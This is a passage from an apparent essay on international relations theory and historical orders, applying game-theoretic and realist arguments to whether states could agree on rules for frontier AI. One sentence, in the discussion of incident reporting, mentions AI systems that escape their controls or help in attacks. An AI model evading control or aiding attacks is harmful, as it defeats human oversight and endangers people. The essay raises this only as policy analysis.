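| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 20 | – |

If each contributor pays 10 and receives 3 for every contribution made, including its own, a single contributor loses 7. Three contributors receive 9 each and lose 1. Four receive 12 each and gain 2, so four is the smallest group whose members gain.

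Four is also the size at which the group is stable. If one member left, the other three would each lose 1 by continuing, so they would stop, and the state that left would get nothing instead of 2. Each member can foresee this, so it stays. A fifth state does better by staying out, because it receives 12 without contributing. If it joined, it would receive 15 but give up 10, leaving it with 5. A group of five would therefore shrink, since any member could leave and the other four would still gain by continuing.

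Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, proves the general rule for the size of the stable group in this kind of problem. It is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of a contribution divided by the benefit it brings to each state. Here, 10 divided by 3 is about 3.3, so the stable group has four states.

Four contributors produce a total net gain of 80 for the ten states, compared with 200 if all ten took part. An agreement that everyone stops if anyone leaves would not secure the larger gain, because if one state left, the other nine could still gain 17 each by continuing. The state that left would have good reason to expect them to meet again and decide to continue. Barrett requires that states still be willing to carry out a threat when the time comes, and with ten states this threat fails that test. Even perfect compliance with signed treaties would not solve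 the problem, because no rule of international law obliges a state to sign.

Barrett also found, less intuitively, that cooperation tends to be least complete where it would do the most good. If each contribution gives every state 6 instead of 3, two states benefit from contributing together even if no one else does, so the other eight do not contribute. The ten states then gain 100 of a possible 500. If each contribution gives only 1.2, nine states have to contribute for it to be worthwhile for them, and the ten gain 18 of a possible 20. Keohane had argued that the number of states, about 150 in 1984, was small enough for cooperation to be manageable. Barrett replied that "small" depends on the problem, and that for some problems even three countries are too many.

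The model does not determine which four states will contribute. All ten would rather be among the six that don't, and equal states have no obvious way to choose. Real states are unequal, which may help, because the largest usually have the most to lose if nobody acts. Bailin's *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* (2001) argues that a group of great powers took over the stabilising role of the United States from the mid-1970s, but could do so only because they had an organisation to work through.

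States can also make free-riding less attractive by reserving some benefits for members. Keohane observed that only IMF members can borrow from the Fund, and that GATT members could deny outsiders their lowest tariffs. A group that shared computing power or access to advanced models only among its members could similarly discourage free-riding on AI, as long as it controlled something outsiders wanted.

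### What kind of good an AI rule provides

In the ten-state example, one state's contribution is as useful as another's and more is always better, which isn't true of many public goods. Barrett (*Why Cooperate?*, 2007) distinguishes goods that depend on the combined efforts of all states, goods that one state can supply for everyone, and weakest-link goods, which depend on the state that contributes least.

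Anomaly (2009), reviewing the book, gives three examples. Slowing climate change depends on total effort, so it can go ahead without a small country such as Monaco. A system for deflecting an asteroid is a "single best effort" good, because one capable country can build it and make everyone safer. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link good, because the virus can spread again from any country where it survives.

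If each state in the ten-state example received its 30 only when all ten contributed, four willing states would contribute 10 each and get nothing. But the temptation to free-ride would also disappear, because once nine states were in, the tenth would gain 20 by joining and nothing by staying out. States find it fairly easy to coordinate when nobody gains by holding out, since each mainly needs to be confident that the others will do their part. Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides on a later paper by Barrett, gives the eradication of smallpox as a success of this type.

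A limit on frontier AI would also need nearly every country to join, but it would lack the incentives that made this possible with smallpox. A country gained nothing by keeping smallpox, whereas one that keeps training more powerful models after its rivals have stopped may get a commercial or military lead. If it values that lead at more than 20, it will stay out even after the other nine have joined. It may also doubt that the danger is real. The Bochum slides add that when states don't know where the threshold for catastrophe lies, they may again be tempted to free-ride, and nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before it could cause a catastrophe.

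How little four willing states achieve depends on how dangerous each unrestrained developer is. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there are ten frontier developers, each in a different state, and that they cause disasters independently of one another.

| Chance that one unrestrained developer causes a disaster | Overall risk with ten unrestrained | Overall risk after four accept the limit |
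|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 65% | 47% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 98.4% |

If each state has a 1 percent chance of causing the disaster, the four states remove well over a third of the danger, and the limit works much like a cut in emissions. They remove almost none of it if the chance is 50 percent, because any one of the remaining six is enough to cause the disaster. So people who disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is will also tend to disagree about whether a partial agreement is worth having.

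Frontier AI developers are concentrated in the United States and China, so the group that must agree is much smaller than ten. Keohane's and Snidal's reasoning both imply that the smaller number should help. But neither of these two states can be replaced by another, whereas any four of the ten equal states would be enough.

Several proposed AI rules depend on the weakest link in this way. A cap on the size or capability of new models does if a single system above the cap could cause the harm. So does a ban on publishing the files of dangerous models, because one release makes a model available everywhere. Rules on protecting those files from theft do too, since thieves can target whichever laboratory guards a comparable model least carefully.

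Safety research is closer to a single best effort, because one laboratory's published method can help all the others. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that governments and companies may underfund such work because it is a public good, and proposes funding it jointly through an international project. A few rich states could do this on their own. But they couldn't make every developer use the project's results, and for the most dangerous systems that is again a weakest-link problem.

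The value of incident reporting depends on members' total effort. The other members learn something from each report of an AI system that escaped its controls or helped in an attack, even if some countries report nothing. Four states can begin by sharing the incidents they know about. Without American and Chinese reports, they would have poor information about frontier systems, but more than they would with no reporting.

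Shared testing methods are easier still, because they mostly require agreement on a standard. A company saves money when it faces one accepted test instead of four different ones, so each new member makes the standard more attractive to the next. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that rivals can cooperate on risk evaluations, risk-management standards and some forms of verification because these give little competitive advantage. It compares AI rivals to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders while sharing safety information. The comparison seems fair for a test of whether a model gives out instructions for making a weapon, but it would be harder to defend for a test that revealed how a company had made its model so capable.

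These modest rules also survive changes of government better. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that long-term cooperation on AI becomes nearly impossible when one administration negotiates safety standards and the next abandons them. If Washington left an agreement on testing methods, the remaining members could keep using those methods. A limit on frontier training would probably not outlast an American departure, because China would have little reason to keep to it.

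## Rival explanations of the order and its decline

Ikenberry and Keohane give different reasons for thinking that an order can outlive its leader, but both believe that institutions change what governments do. Realists doubt this. Other critics say that Ikenberry and Keohane misdescribed the order or misidentified the causes of its decline. The dispute matters for AI because a treaty that merely reflects the balance of power will last only until that balance shifts.

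### Power before institutions

John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago made a blunt realist case in "Bound to Fail" (2019). Realists start from the fact that no authority above states can protect them, so each has to look after its own safety. Mearsheimer argued that when two or more great powers exist, they put security first and build orders to compete with each other. He therefore denied that the American-led order of the Cold War was liberal. He called it "bounded", meaning that it left out a rival great power, and thought its purpose was to help the West compete with the Soviet Union.

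Mearsheimer argues that a great power can safely spread its political system only when it has no rival to fear. The United States was in that position after 1991. It extended its Cold War institutions to former enemies, opened trade and finance further, and promoted democracy, sometimes by force. He thinks these policies destroyed the order they were supposed to build. Invasions meant to install democracy met nationalist resistance. International bodies took over decisions that voters thought belonged to their own governments. Freer trade eliminated jobs in the West and made China rich enough to become a great power, so the United States was no longer the only one.

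Output figures fit the last step. *Power without Ideology*, a 2026 essay in The Ideas Letter, reports that the share of world output produced by the G7, the club of rich democracies, fell from 51.9 percent in 1980 to 28.3 percent in 2025 at purchasing power parity, while China's share grew more than ninefold. Western openness explains only part of this shift, since China began its own market reforms in 1978.

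Mearsheimer's forecast has been less accurate than his diagnosis. He expected a "thin" global order, in which rivals would still agree on arms control and on keeping the world economy running, and under it two competing "thick" orders, one led by Washington and one by Beijing. Since 2025, however, the United States has put tariffs on its allies and threatened to take Greenland from one of them. This is hard to explain as a response to Chinese power, because a country preparing to compete with China should be gathering allies.

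Other realists dispute Ikenberry's claim that a strong state can bind itself. Schweller wrote in his 2001 review that institutions "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states". Either strong states control them and they bind only weak states, or they are independent and have no power over strong ones. In *A Flawed Framework* (2019), Charles Glaser accepts that a powerful state suffers when it breaks an agreement. But if the stakes are high enough, it gains more than it loses, and the losses come later. Weak states joining an alliance worry about these high-stakes cases, in which their protector refuses to fight a major war for them or turns against them.

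His most persuasive evidence is a case where governments could have relied on binding but chose not to. After the Second World War, Britain and France feared a rearmed West Germany. A purely European institution might have constrained it, and some American officials favoured one, but British and French leaders did not trust such an institution to restrain Germany and wanted American power on the continent.

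Glaser argues that they accepted an ally much stronger than Germany because the Soviet threat was worse and they believed the United States had little wish to exploit them. He says they believed this because the country was a democracy and had historically been reluctant to involve itself in Europe's security. This explains the European alarm of early 2026 rather well. If confidence depended on beliefs about American intentions, a president who threatened Danish territory could destroy it in a few weeks, and NATO's procedures could not replace it.

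### Do institutions act earlier than realists look?

Jervis, Nau and Schweller argued over replies to Schweller's review in an exchange of letters, *Institutionalized Disagreement* (2002). Robert Jervis, a Columbia political scientist, conceded that institutions are too weak to stop a great power once its leaders have decided to break the rules. He thought institutions matter earlier, by shaping what governments want and what tools they have when they make that decision.

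Jervis's best example is chemical warfare. The armed forces of Britain, Germany and the United States disliked chemical weapons and neglected them between the wars, so leaders in the Second World War found them much less attractive than they would have after a decade of investment. Jervis admitted that this example came from domestic politics, where institutions should be stronger. His international example is Germany, which has no nuclear weapons partly because NATO had met many of West Germany's needs for security and status. He acknowledged that this policy was mostly American, but doubted that Washington could have carried it out without the alliance.

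Schweller replied that such an argument is very hard to disprove, because its defenders can always say that states would have broken the rules more often without the institutions. He proposed a test. If Jervis is right, states should depart from the rules less often over time, even as the hegemon's power declines. If they depart from them more often while the hegemon is clearly declining, the institutions mostly reflected its power.

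The events of 2025 and 2026 don't fit this test neatly, because the largest departures came from the hegemon itself, which is not clearly in decline. Jervis did say that power and insularity let the United States resist much of this socialisation, and he thought Europeans had absorbed more of it. The recent record supports him on that point, since European governments have kept using the rules while Washington has abandoned many of them. But Europe is also weaker, and weak states have more to gain from rules, so a realist would have predicted the same behaviour.

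Glaser's other complaint, that the theory of the liberal order is "inward looking", matters more for AI. The theory explains how members get along with each other, but he argues that cooperation between adversaries is harder to explain and more important. The Soviet Union was outside the alliances and open markets and was not a democracy, so the theory gave Americans almost no guidance on dealing with it. China has joined the trading system, but the alliances in Asia are now directed against it.

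Realists disagree about whether rivals must compete. In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, Mearsheimer (2026) reviews 226 years of great-power competition and concludes that "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete" (quoted in India's World). Defensive realists such as Glaser hold that competing is sometimes more dangerous than cooperating. A state that arms itself may lose the arms race, or lead a rival that had no hostile plans to make some. Restraint can signal peaceful intentions, and an arms control agreement can stop the other side from gaining the means to attack. But the rival may also cheat or mistake restraint for weakness. Governments therefore have to compare the risks case by case, and cooperation can be the better choice even without a hegemon or shared ideology.

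### Acharya's multiplex world

Amitav Acharya, of American University in Washington, thinks that people debating whether the liberal order can survive misunderstand its past. In *The End of American World Order* (2014) and later work, he argues that for most of its history the order was an arrangement among the United States, Western Europe and a few partners, and that it was never global. The Soviet bloc, China, India and much of the rest of the world, in his account, stayed outside it or benefited little from it.

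Some of the order's defenders concede much of this. In *The International Order Is Not Dead Yet* (2026), Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Moscow, writes that the old system was not very liberal, was international for only a few years and was rarely orderly. The Soviet Union never joined the main economic institutions, and millions died in wars during the Cold War.

Acharya calls what is replacing American dominance a "multiplex" world, after the cinemas where audiences choose among films by different directors showing under one roof. Discussions of multipolarity usually count great powers, but Acharya's rule-makers also include regional organisations, companies, foundations and smaller states, and none of them is in charge of the whole. He expects conflict in such a world, but he doesn't think order needs a single manager.

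Trade provides the best evidence for him. When the United States left the Trans-Pacific Partnership in 2017, the other members kept the pact, renamed it and later expanded it. McFaul also cites the European Union's recent trade deals with India and the South American bloc Mercosur, as well as China's growing collection of international groups and banks. Governments that have lost confidence in Washington still make rules, with whatever partners are available.

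In *Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?* (Journal of Democracy, July 2026), Cottiero, Hafner-Burton and colleagues predict overlapping regional orders with weakened universal institutions at the centre. They regard this as a loss that becomes harder to reverse the longer it lasts, because American disengagement lets autocratic rivals set the agenda of international bodies. They and Acharya agree on much of the description but disagree about how much the weak centre matters. A weak centre would matter far more for a limit on frontier AI than for trade.

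The Ideas Letter essay disputes the description itself. It foresees a pyramid, with the United States and China at the top, then India, Russia and the European Union, then the middle powers. Each large state would dominate its own neighbourhood, much as Franklin Roosevelt imagined when he proposed "Four Policemen" to Stalin in 1943. Small countries would have less choice in such a world than Acharya's audience has. As evidence, the essay notes that China did little when American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, or when the United States went to war with Iran. This is weak evidence that Beijing accepts spheres of influence, since China may have lacked the means to intervene. Carney's trade deal in Beijing also crosses the supposed boundaries between spheres, which fit the recent use of force better than they fit commerce.

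### Three ways out of American hegemony

In *Exit from Hegemony* (2020), Alexander Cooley and Daniel Nexon describe three ways the American order breaks down. Rival powers challenge it from above by contesting its rules and building their own institutions. Smaller states leave it from below by finding other patrons. Movements inside the leading states, many of them on the nationalist right, turn their own governments against it.

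The part about patrons is the most original. In the 1990s, a poor country that needed a loan or protection had few places to go except Washington and its allies, and it usually had to accept conditions on economic policy or human rights. Chinese money and Russian arms ended that monopoly. A new patron only has to offer something comparable with fewer conditions, without convincing anyone that its political system is better. Even a client that stays with Washington can then bargain harder. In 2009, after Russia promised it about $2 billion in loans and aid, Kyrgyzstan announced that it would close an American air base. It then let the Americans stay for more than three times the previous rent.

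America's closest allies are a harder case. *After the unravelling* (West 2026) records a talk about them by Thomas Wright of the Brookings Institution, who served on Joe Biden's National Security Council staff. Wright thinks Trump's treatment of the allies should have been enough to split the alliances, but that fear has kept them together. Europe cannot deter Russia without the United States, and many Asian countries feel exposed to China. These governments put up with Washington while they spend more on defence and build partnerships that don't depend on it. Cooley and Nexon could reasonably call this the beginning of an exit, but a theory that counts both leaving and staying nervously as exit is hard to prove wrong.

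Some of the pressure to leave comes from American policy. In a 2025 Foreign Affairs essay, republished by Kritik Bakış as *The End of the Long American Century*, Keohane and Joseph Nye concede to Trump that when a country buys more than it sells, its partners usually have more to lose from a trade war, because it has more imports to tax. By their figures, China sells the United States about three times as much as it buys, and Mexico sells more than twice as much. Washington can therefore extract real concessions. But partners that come to see it as an unreliable bully will reduce their dependence on it when they can, which will shrink its leverage. China can also retaliate outside ordinary trade, by punishing firms such as Apple and Boeing or withholding rare minerals.

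### One president or a lasting division?

McFaul argues that the American retreat is mostly one man's work and can be reversed, since polls show that Americans value allies and don't want to act alone. Yet in the same essay he writes that American hegemonic power has peaked and that taxpayers will no longer subsidise the public goods that supported the system. Under those conditions, a new president could repair relations with some allies but could hardly restore the country's old role.

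Wright sees two lasting views of America's place in the world, one internationalist and one "America First", each with its own voters, ideas and officials ready to staff a government. The two parties have divided the presidency almost equally over the past eighty years, and he expects it to keep changing hands. But policy now moves further each time. The average American tariff rose from about 2.4 percent in January 2025 to 17.9 percent that November. He suggests that other countries' adjustment to these swings may be the main feature of the next twenty years, more than any American decline.

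Wright has the stronger argument. Both main candidates opposed the Trans-Pacific Partnership in 2016, and Rubio made a complete case against the postwar order in 2025. Neither can be explained by one person's temperament.

Wright also defines the order differently from Ikenberry, by restraints that the major powers observed for decades more than by institutions. These powers did not normally conquer their neighbours, they kept trade roughly reciprocal, and the United States let its allies become partners. He holds that Russia, China and the United States each decided to break a restraint. He thinks nobody can rebuild the order until leaders in all three capitals again agree on what aims are permissible, and he doubts they will agree before Xi, Putin and Trump have all left office.

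### Did hypocrisy weaken the rules?

Scholars have long made Carney's complaint that the strongest states exempted themselves. Patrick Porter, writing for the Cato Institute in 2018, argued that talk of a "liberal order" leaves out the violence, coercion and compromise that marked postwar diplomacy. McFaul saw a small example as an Obama official in 2011, during negotiations over Russia's entry into the WTO. The Americans bent the rules so that their car companies could keep Russian subsidies, and made Moscow accept pork raised with a feed additive that the European Union and China had banned, though Russia later banned the pork anyway.

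In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 13-7 on The False Promise of Liberal Order*, a scholarly discussion of Porter's book, William Wohlforth points out that hypocrisy runs through all international politics, so if it is the worst charge against the liberal order, the order isn't doing badly. Another contributor answers that decades of hypocrisy may be different, because the double standard over who may have nuclear weapons has produced a cynicism that could hurt the United States when it next seeks support against a country such as Iran.

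American conduct since 1990 is a rough test of whether the rules had force. That year the United States asked for and got the Security Council's permission to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia without its permission. In 2003 the United States failed to get a new resolution on Iraq, invaded anyway, and argued that earlier resolutions already authorised the invasion. McFaul writes that Trump never asked the Security Council, NATO or Congress before bombing Iran or seizing Maduro.

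Governments spend months at the United Nations looking for legal cover only if they think others care about the law, so the Iraq episode suggests that the rule had some force, although too little to prevent the war. By the same reasoning, the end of the pretence is a worse sign than false justifications were, because a state that no longer bothers to justify itself has concluded that breaking the rule will do it little harm.

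Greenland suggests that violating the norm against annexation still has consequences. Trump backed down at Davos in January 2026, and McFaul credits European unity, the stock market, Congress and public opinion, along with the norm itself. Nobody can cleanly separate the norm's effect from the others, since Europeans united and Americans objected partly because they thought annexation was wrong.

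The evidence that one state's hypocrisy leads others to break rules is weaker than critics suppose. When Vladimir Putin annexed Crimea in 2014, he cited Kosovo as a precedent. The precedent helped him justify the annexation, but Russia had its own reasons to want Crimea and might well have taken it anyway. Hypocrisy probably does more damage among governments with no stake in a dispute, because they have less reason to make sacrifices for a rule when the states that wrote it have ignored it.

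### What each account predicts for AI rules

None of these theories was developed with AI in mind, so the predictions below are inferences from their logic. Mearsheimer and Glaser have separate rows because they disagree about whether rivals can safely exercise restraint.

| Account | What it implies for AI rules | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mearsheimer's realism | Washington and Beijing write rules for their own camps; any joint rule leaves the race for the best systems alone | Both accept a limit on their most capable systems while each still thinks it could win |
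| Glaser's defensive realism | The two can agree on a limit if each can detect cheating before it becomes dangerous | Checks work and both sides see the race as dangerous, yet they still refuse |
| Acharya's multiplex world | Regional bodies, firms and coalitions produce many overlapping rules without one leader | Most countries simply adopt the rules of whichever superpower supplies their AI |
| Cooley and Nexon's exits | Countries choose suppliers with fewer safety conditions, and domestic movements overturn agreements | Countries accept strict conditions although a rival offers comparable AI without them |
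| The hypocrisy charge | Other states resist rules that exempt their authors' own armed forces or companies | Most states join such a rule and keep to it for years |

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Niall Ferguson (June 2026) described two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers, and saw little sign of an arms control agreement. Mearsheimer would expect this, as would Glaser if neither government yet trusts the available checks, and Cooley and Nexon given the politics in Washington, so the lack of a treaty doesn't favor any of these explanations over the others.

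A change of president would provide better evidence about which explanation is right. If an internationalist administration took office and still refused a limit that inspectors could verify, the obstacle would look more like rivalry with China than "America First" politics. If it agreed to such a limit and its successor kept the agreement, Wright's view that foreign policy alternates between administrations would need revision, as would Cooley and Nexon's emphasis on domestic movements.

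On Jervis's account, chemical weapons tempted leaders less in the Second World War because their armies had neglected them beforehand. An AI rule could work the same way only if it were adopted before governments and companies had built the systems it covers and reorganised their armed forces and businesses around them. After that, it would work only if a powerful state agreed to give up something it already relied on, and Schweller and Glaser think institutions are weakest in such cases.

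## What happened when earlier orders lost their leader

Only a few earlier orders can be used to test these theories. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry explains the differences between the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945 mainly by how far ahead the winner was and how democratic its partners were. He argues that Britain could do little with autocratic partners in 1815, that Woodrow Wilson had suitable partners in 1919 but squandered the chance, and that the United States in 1945 had democratic partners and a far larger lead.

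In *Pushing Restraint*, the historian J. M. Roberts (2001) liked the advice in Ikenberry's book that America should restrain itself, but complained that the book needed more history. It covers four large episodes, the last being the end of the Cold War, in about 170 pages. Roberts found the accounts brief, conventional and too focused on institutions, when the settlements were about much else. He also objected to the phrase "leading state", because a state may lead in some matters and not others, and other governments may dispute its authority. Some orders never clearly had a leader, which makes it hard to say what happens when an order loses one.

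### The Concert of Europe

After defeating Napoleon, Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia agreed to manage Europe's affairs together, an arrangement historians call the Concert of Europe. Lascurettes (2017), in *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today*, ranks Britain first in wealth and Russia first in potential power, while Austria's foreign minister, Metternich, had great influence through diplomacy. In March 1814 the four powers committed to their alliance for at least twenty years, longer than any state had promised before. The following year they agreed to meet periodically, and in 1818 they admitted France, the country they had defeated.

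The great powers' most important rule was that none of them would change the map of Europe without consulting the others. They had no permanent staff, no formal veto and few written procedures, yet Lascurettes finds that they often kept to the rule when they would have gained by breaking it. Russia repeatedly held back from exploiting the Ottoman Empire's weakness, and Britain accepted a neutral Netherlands that it could have turned into a satellite. No European state disappeared between 1815 and 1859, and the great powers did not fight one another until the Crimean War of 1853–56.

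Under the Concert, three autocracies cooperated with parliamentary Britain for almost forty years, which is evidence against Ikenberry's view that democracies make the best partners. Roberts adds that foreign statesmen were often exasperated that British governments could not bind their successors. The Concert is good evidence that great powers with different systems of government can cooperate, as Washington and Beijing would have to do to agree on an AI limit. But it is a poor model for the limit itself, because an AI limit has to be definite, and Lascurettes thinks vagueness often saved the Concert by letting the powers set aside questions they couldn't settle.

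After liberal risings in Spain and Naples in 1820, the three eastern monarchies claimed a general right to intervene against revolutions, which Britain refused to recognise. Some historians date the Concert's end to that dispute, and others to 1914. Lascurettes places it between the revolutions of 1848, which drove Metternich from office, and the Crimean War, in which Britain and France fought Russia. The new leaders had little experience of the system and worried more about opinion at home. According to EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, the Concert worked fairly well until the early 1860s, and the peace congress of 1856 was its high point because the powers had kept the Crimean War from spreading.

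British power was not declining at any of these dates. Britain was the leading industrial and naval state of the 1850s, so the Concert lost its founders and their habits while its richest member was as strong as ever. Ambassadors' conferences kept settling smaller disputes until 1914 but did not prevent Prussia's wars against Austria in 1866 and France in 1870.

Slantchev (2005), in *Territory and Commitment*, attributes the long peace to the division of territory instead. In his account, the negotiators at Vienna gave each power a share roughly in line with its military strength, so the strongest had little reason to want more. Any power that tried to take more would harm others that had the motive and the means to resist. The settlement therefore enforced itself, without an organisation or any change in what governments wanted. This explanation works well for central Europe, where the negotiators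 had redrawn the borders. It seems less complete for the Ottoman lands, which the settlement left out. Regular consultation probably helped the powers contain repeated crises there for decades, until they failed to do so in 1853.

### The settlement of 1919

Wilson wanted the League of Nations to be the opposite of the Concert, with common rules instead of bargains among great powers. The French prime minister, Georges Clemenceau, wanted a harsher peace that would stop Germany from threatening France again. *How Woodrow Wilson Lost the Peace* (The American Interest, 2019) points out that Wilson was also hostile to German militarism, which made a generous settlement even harder.

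The United States had the world's largest economy, but Roberts notes that it demobilised so fast that its military power almost vanished when treaty talks had hardly begun. According to FPRI (2016), an American foreign policy institute, Wilson believed the League would solve any outstanding problems once it was running, so he saw no need to change the treaty before ratification. He collapsed in September 1919 while campaigning for the treaty. The Senate rejected it that November and again in March 1920.

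Ikenberry concludes that a bargain was within reach, and that Wilson's stubbornness and poor use of American power did much to prevent it. This seems partly right, because many senators would have accepted League membership with reservations, which Wilson told his supporters to vote against. *The Settlement*, a chapter on the Paris treaties, gives an explanation that depends less on Wilson's conduct. The treaties stabilised the border between France and Germany and created new states that survived, but they failed to answer the "German Question", and another world war followed within a generation. American membership would have helped answer it only if Americans had been willing to fight for France or Poland, and in the 1930s Congress passed neutrality laws to keep the country out of such a war.

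The League of Nations operated without the United States until it dissolved in 1946. Britain and France led it, but they did not get Japan out of Manchuria or Italy out of Ethiopia. Some of the technical work did better. The International Labour Organization, which the same peace conference created, gained the United States as a member in 1934 and still exists.

### The breakdown of the 1930s

Britain's decline is the clearest case of a leader losing the means to lead. Before 1914, Britain lent heavily abroad and kept its market open to the world's goods. After the First World War it could no longer afford that role, although in 1925 it returned to the gold standard, under which governments exchanged their money for a fixed amount of gold.

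Eichengreen and DeLong's *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939* describes how the crisis of 1931 spread from Vienna. German banks held deposits there, and London merchant banks had lent to Germany, so the panic moved to Berlin and then to London and New York. Nobody lent enough to stop it. In Kindleberger's words, "the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't". Britain left the gold standard that September.

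Schein's *Exceptions to the Rule* quotes an estimate by Barry Eichengreen and Douglas Irwin that world trade fell by 50 percent in dollar value between 1929 and 1932, and by nearly 30 percent in volume. Falling prices account for the difference. By the first quarter of 1933, trade was worth 65 percent less in gold dollars than four years earlier, according to a League of Nations estimate reported in *Four Years' Trade* (1933) in the New Zealand Herald.

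Madsen (2001), in *Trade Barriers and the Collapse of World Trade During the Great Depression*, used data from 17 countries to estimate how much each cause reduced the volume of trade.

| Cause | Effect on real world trade, 1929–32 |
|---|---|
| Falling incomes | −14% |
| Deliberate tariff increases | −8% |
| Tariffs that grew heavier as prices fell | −5% |
| Quotas and other barriers | −6% |

Falling prices, the third cause, raise the tariff rate on a fixed duty without any new law. A $1 duty on a $10 coat is a 10 percent tariff, but if the coat's price falls to $5, the same duty is a 20 percent tariff.

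Barriers of all kinds make up 19 of Madsen's 33 points. *When Britain Turned Inward* (de Bromhead et al., 2020) reports that recent research has mostly given barriers a smaller role, because the fall in incomes was large enough to explain most of the collapse alone. The Cato Institute's *Smoot-Hawley Trade War*, by contrast, finds that the trade war over the American tariff of 1930 had a large effect. Kindleberger's argument doesn't depend on which is right, because it is about lending as well as open markets.

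Trade also moved into blocs. League of Nations figures in de Bromhead and colleagues' paper show that Japan sent 35 percent of its exports to its own sphere of influence in 1929 and 63 percent in 1938. Germany more than doubled the share of its imports that came from six countries in south-eastern Europe.

Eichengreen instead attributes the slump's speed and depth to banking crises, the collapse of the gold standard and American monetary mistakes. He attributes the recovery partly to governments leaving gold, which freed them to adopt better monetary policies. If he is right, countries were better off without one of the rules that ended in the 1930s. A generous lender might have prevented the panic of 1931, but it might also have prolonged a harmful system.

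Little monetary cooperation survived. A world conference in London failed in 1933 after Franklin Roosevelt refused to stabilise the dollar, and the United States, Britain and France reached only a loose currency agreement in 1936. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks had founded in 1930, survived, but governments did not agree on new monetary rules until 1944, when the United States was ready to lead.

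### The settlement of 1945

The United States was far stronger in 1945 than Britain had been in 1815, but Roberts lists limits on its power that Ikenberry's account leaves out. The Red Army held Eastern Europe, and Americans wanted their soldiers home and wartime economic controls lifted. The Soviet Union also helped shape the UN Charter, so the UN, the widest part of the postwar order, was never purely an American design.

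Alex Roland (2003), a historian at Duke University, explains in his review of the book that Ikenberry sees two American orders after the war. One contained the communist bloc through ordinary economic and military power. The other, to which strategic restraint belongs, tied the United States to Western Europe and Japan through common institutions. Even the shared danger of atomic weapons did not produce an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which rejected the American Baruch Plan for international control of them.

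Fear of the Soviet Union, rather than their institutions, could explain why Western countries held together. Ikenberry accepts that the Cold War makes the effect of institutions hard to measure, so he relies heavily on their survival after 1989 as evidence.

The Soviet threat can't explain why the IMF, the World Bank and the UN exist, but it probably explains much of the money and many of the troops that made them effective. Governments designed the first two in July 1944 and signed the UN Charter in June 1945, before Washington treated the Soviet Union as its main enemy. The costly commitments came later, with Marshall Plan aid in 1948 and NATO in 1949. In between, the economic rules worked badly. Britain made the pound freely convertible in July 1947, as an American loan required, but had to give up after about five weeks. Western Europe's main currencies became convertible only at the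 end of 1958.

### The end of the gold link in 1971

Under the monetary rules of 1944, other countries fixed their currencies to the dollar, and the United States sold gold to foreign governments at $35 an ounce. By the late 1960s foreigners held far more dollars than American gold could cover. On 15 August 1971 Richard Nixon stopped the sales without consulting his allies, and put a 10 percent surcharge on imports to make the allies raise the value of their currencies. They agreed to new rates in December, and he dropped the surcharge. By March 1973 the new fixed rates had collapsed too, and the major currencies were floating.

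The IMF had lost its main job, which was to oversee fixed exchange rates. Its members amended its charter in 1978 to let each country choose its own exchange rate arrangement, and it turned to monitoring economies and lending to countries in debt crises. Members of the GATT finished another round of trade negotiations in 1979, and the dollar remained the world's main reserve currency. This resilience impressed Keohane, but the organisations survived partly by giving up the rule that had bound the United States most tightly. A limit on frontier AI would be more like that rule than like the IMF, because an organisation that outlived the limit would no longer restrain anyone.

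American protection also helped keep the allies cooperative. West Germany depended on American troops, and its central bank had promised in 1967 not to exchange its dollars for gold. Floating exchange rates also required less of governments, which no longer had to defend an agreed price for their currencies.

Kindleberger published his book in 1973, while this was going on, and ended it with a list of possible futures. The good ones were renewed American leadership, European leadership, or international institutions with real authority. He thought the institutions were the most attractive option and perhaps the least likely. In the bad ones, America and Europe competed to lead, or one was unable to lead and the other unwilling, or each kept a veto and proposed nothing. Any binding AI rule faces a danger close to the last of these, with China in Europe's place.

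### The limits of historical comparison

The cases differ in whether the leader was still strong when its order got into trouble, and in whether it still wanted that order.

| Crisis | Was the leader still the strongest state? | Did it still want the order? | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1848–56 | Britain was, in wealth | Partly | Great-power conferences, until 1914 |
| 1919–20 | The United States was, in output | The president did, but too few senators | The League, until 1946 |
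| 1929–33 | Britain was not | Yes, until it became too costly | A few technical bodies |
| 1971–73 | The United States was, by a smaller margin | Mostly | The IMF, the GATT and the alliances |
| 2025–26 | The United States is | Largely not | Not yet known |

Four cases are too few to separate causes that occurred together. Prosperity, American leadership, dense institutions, a common enemy and nuclear weapons were all present after 1945, and any of them might account for the peace among the great powers. The cases aren't independent either. Wilson designed the League in reaction to the Concert, and after the League failed, Roosevelt used the Concert as a guide for the Security Council. If the third settlement worked best, that may be because its designers had learned from the first two.

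Roberts also asks why Ikenberry chose these cases and left out the congresses of 1856 and 1878, which helped Europe manage the decline of the Ottoman Empire for about half a century without a major war. Including them would probably have strengthened the case for institutions. It would also have shown that great powers can revise an order without first fighting a war on the scale of the world wars, which is what anyone negotiating over AI hopes for.

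The historical cases are least useful for the last row of the table, because no earlier leader turned against so much of its own order while it was still the strongest state. The US Senate came closest in 1919 and 1920, but it rejected an order that the United States had not yet begun to lead. Nixon broke one central rule but kept most of the others.

George W. Bush's administration is a partial precedent. In *Liberal Leviathan*, Ikenberry calls it a puzzle for his earlier theory. The strong version of that theory was that the United States had tied itself into too many institutions to get out, yet Bush tried. The weaker version was that a president would not want to leave them and would be penalized for trying. Bush retreated from his policies in his last years, which fits the idea of a penalty. The second Trump administration has gone much further. It backed down over Greenland but has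 not made a comparable retreat across its foreign policy.

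## What happened to institutions that states left or blocked

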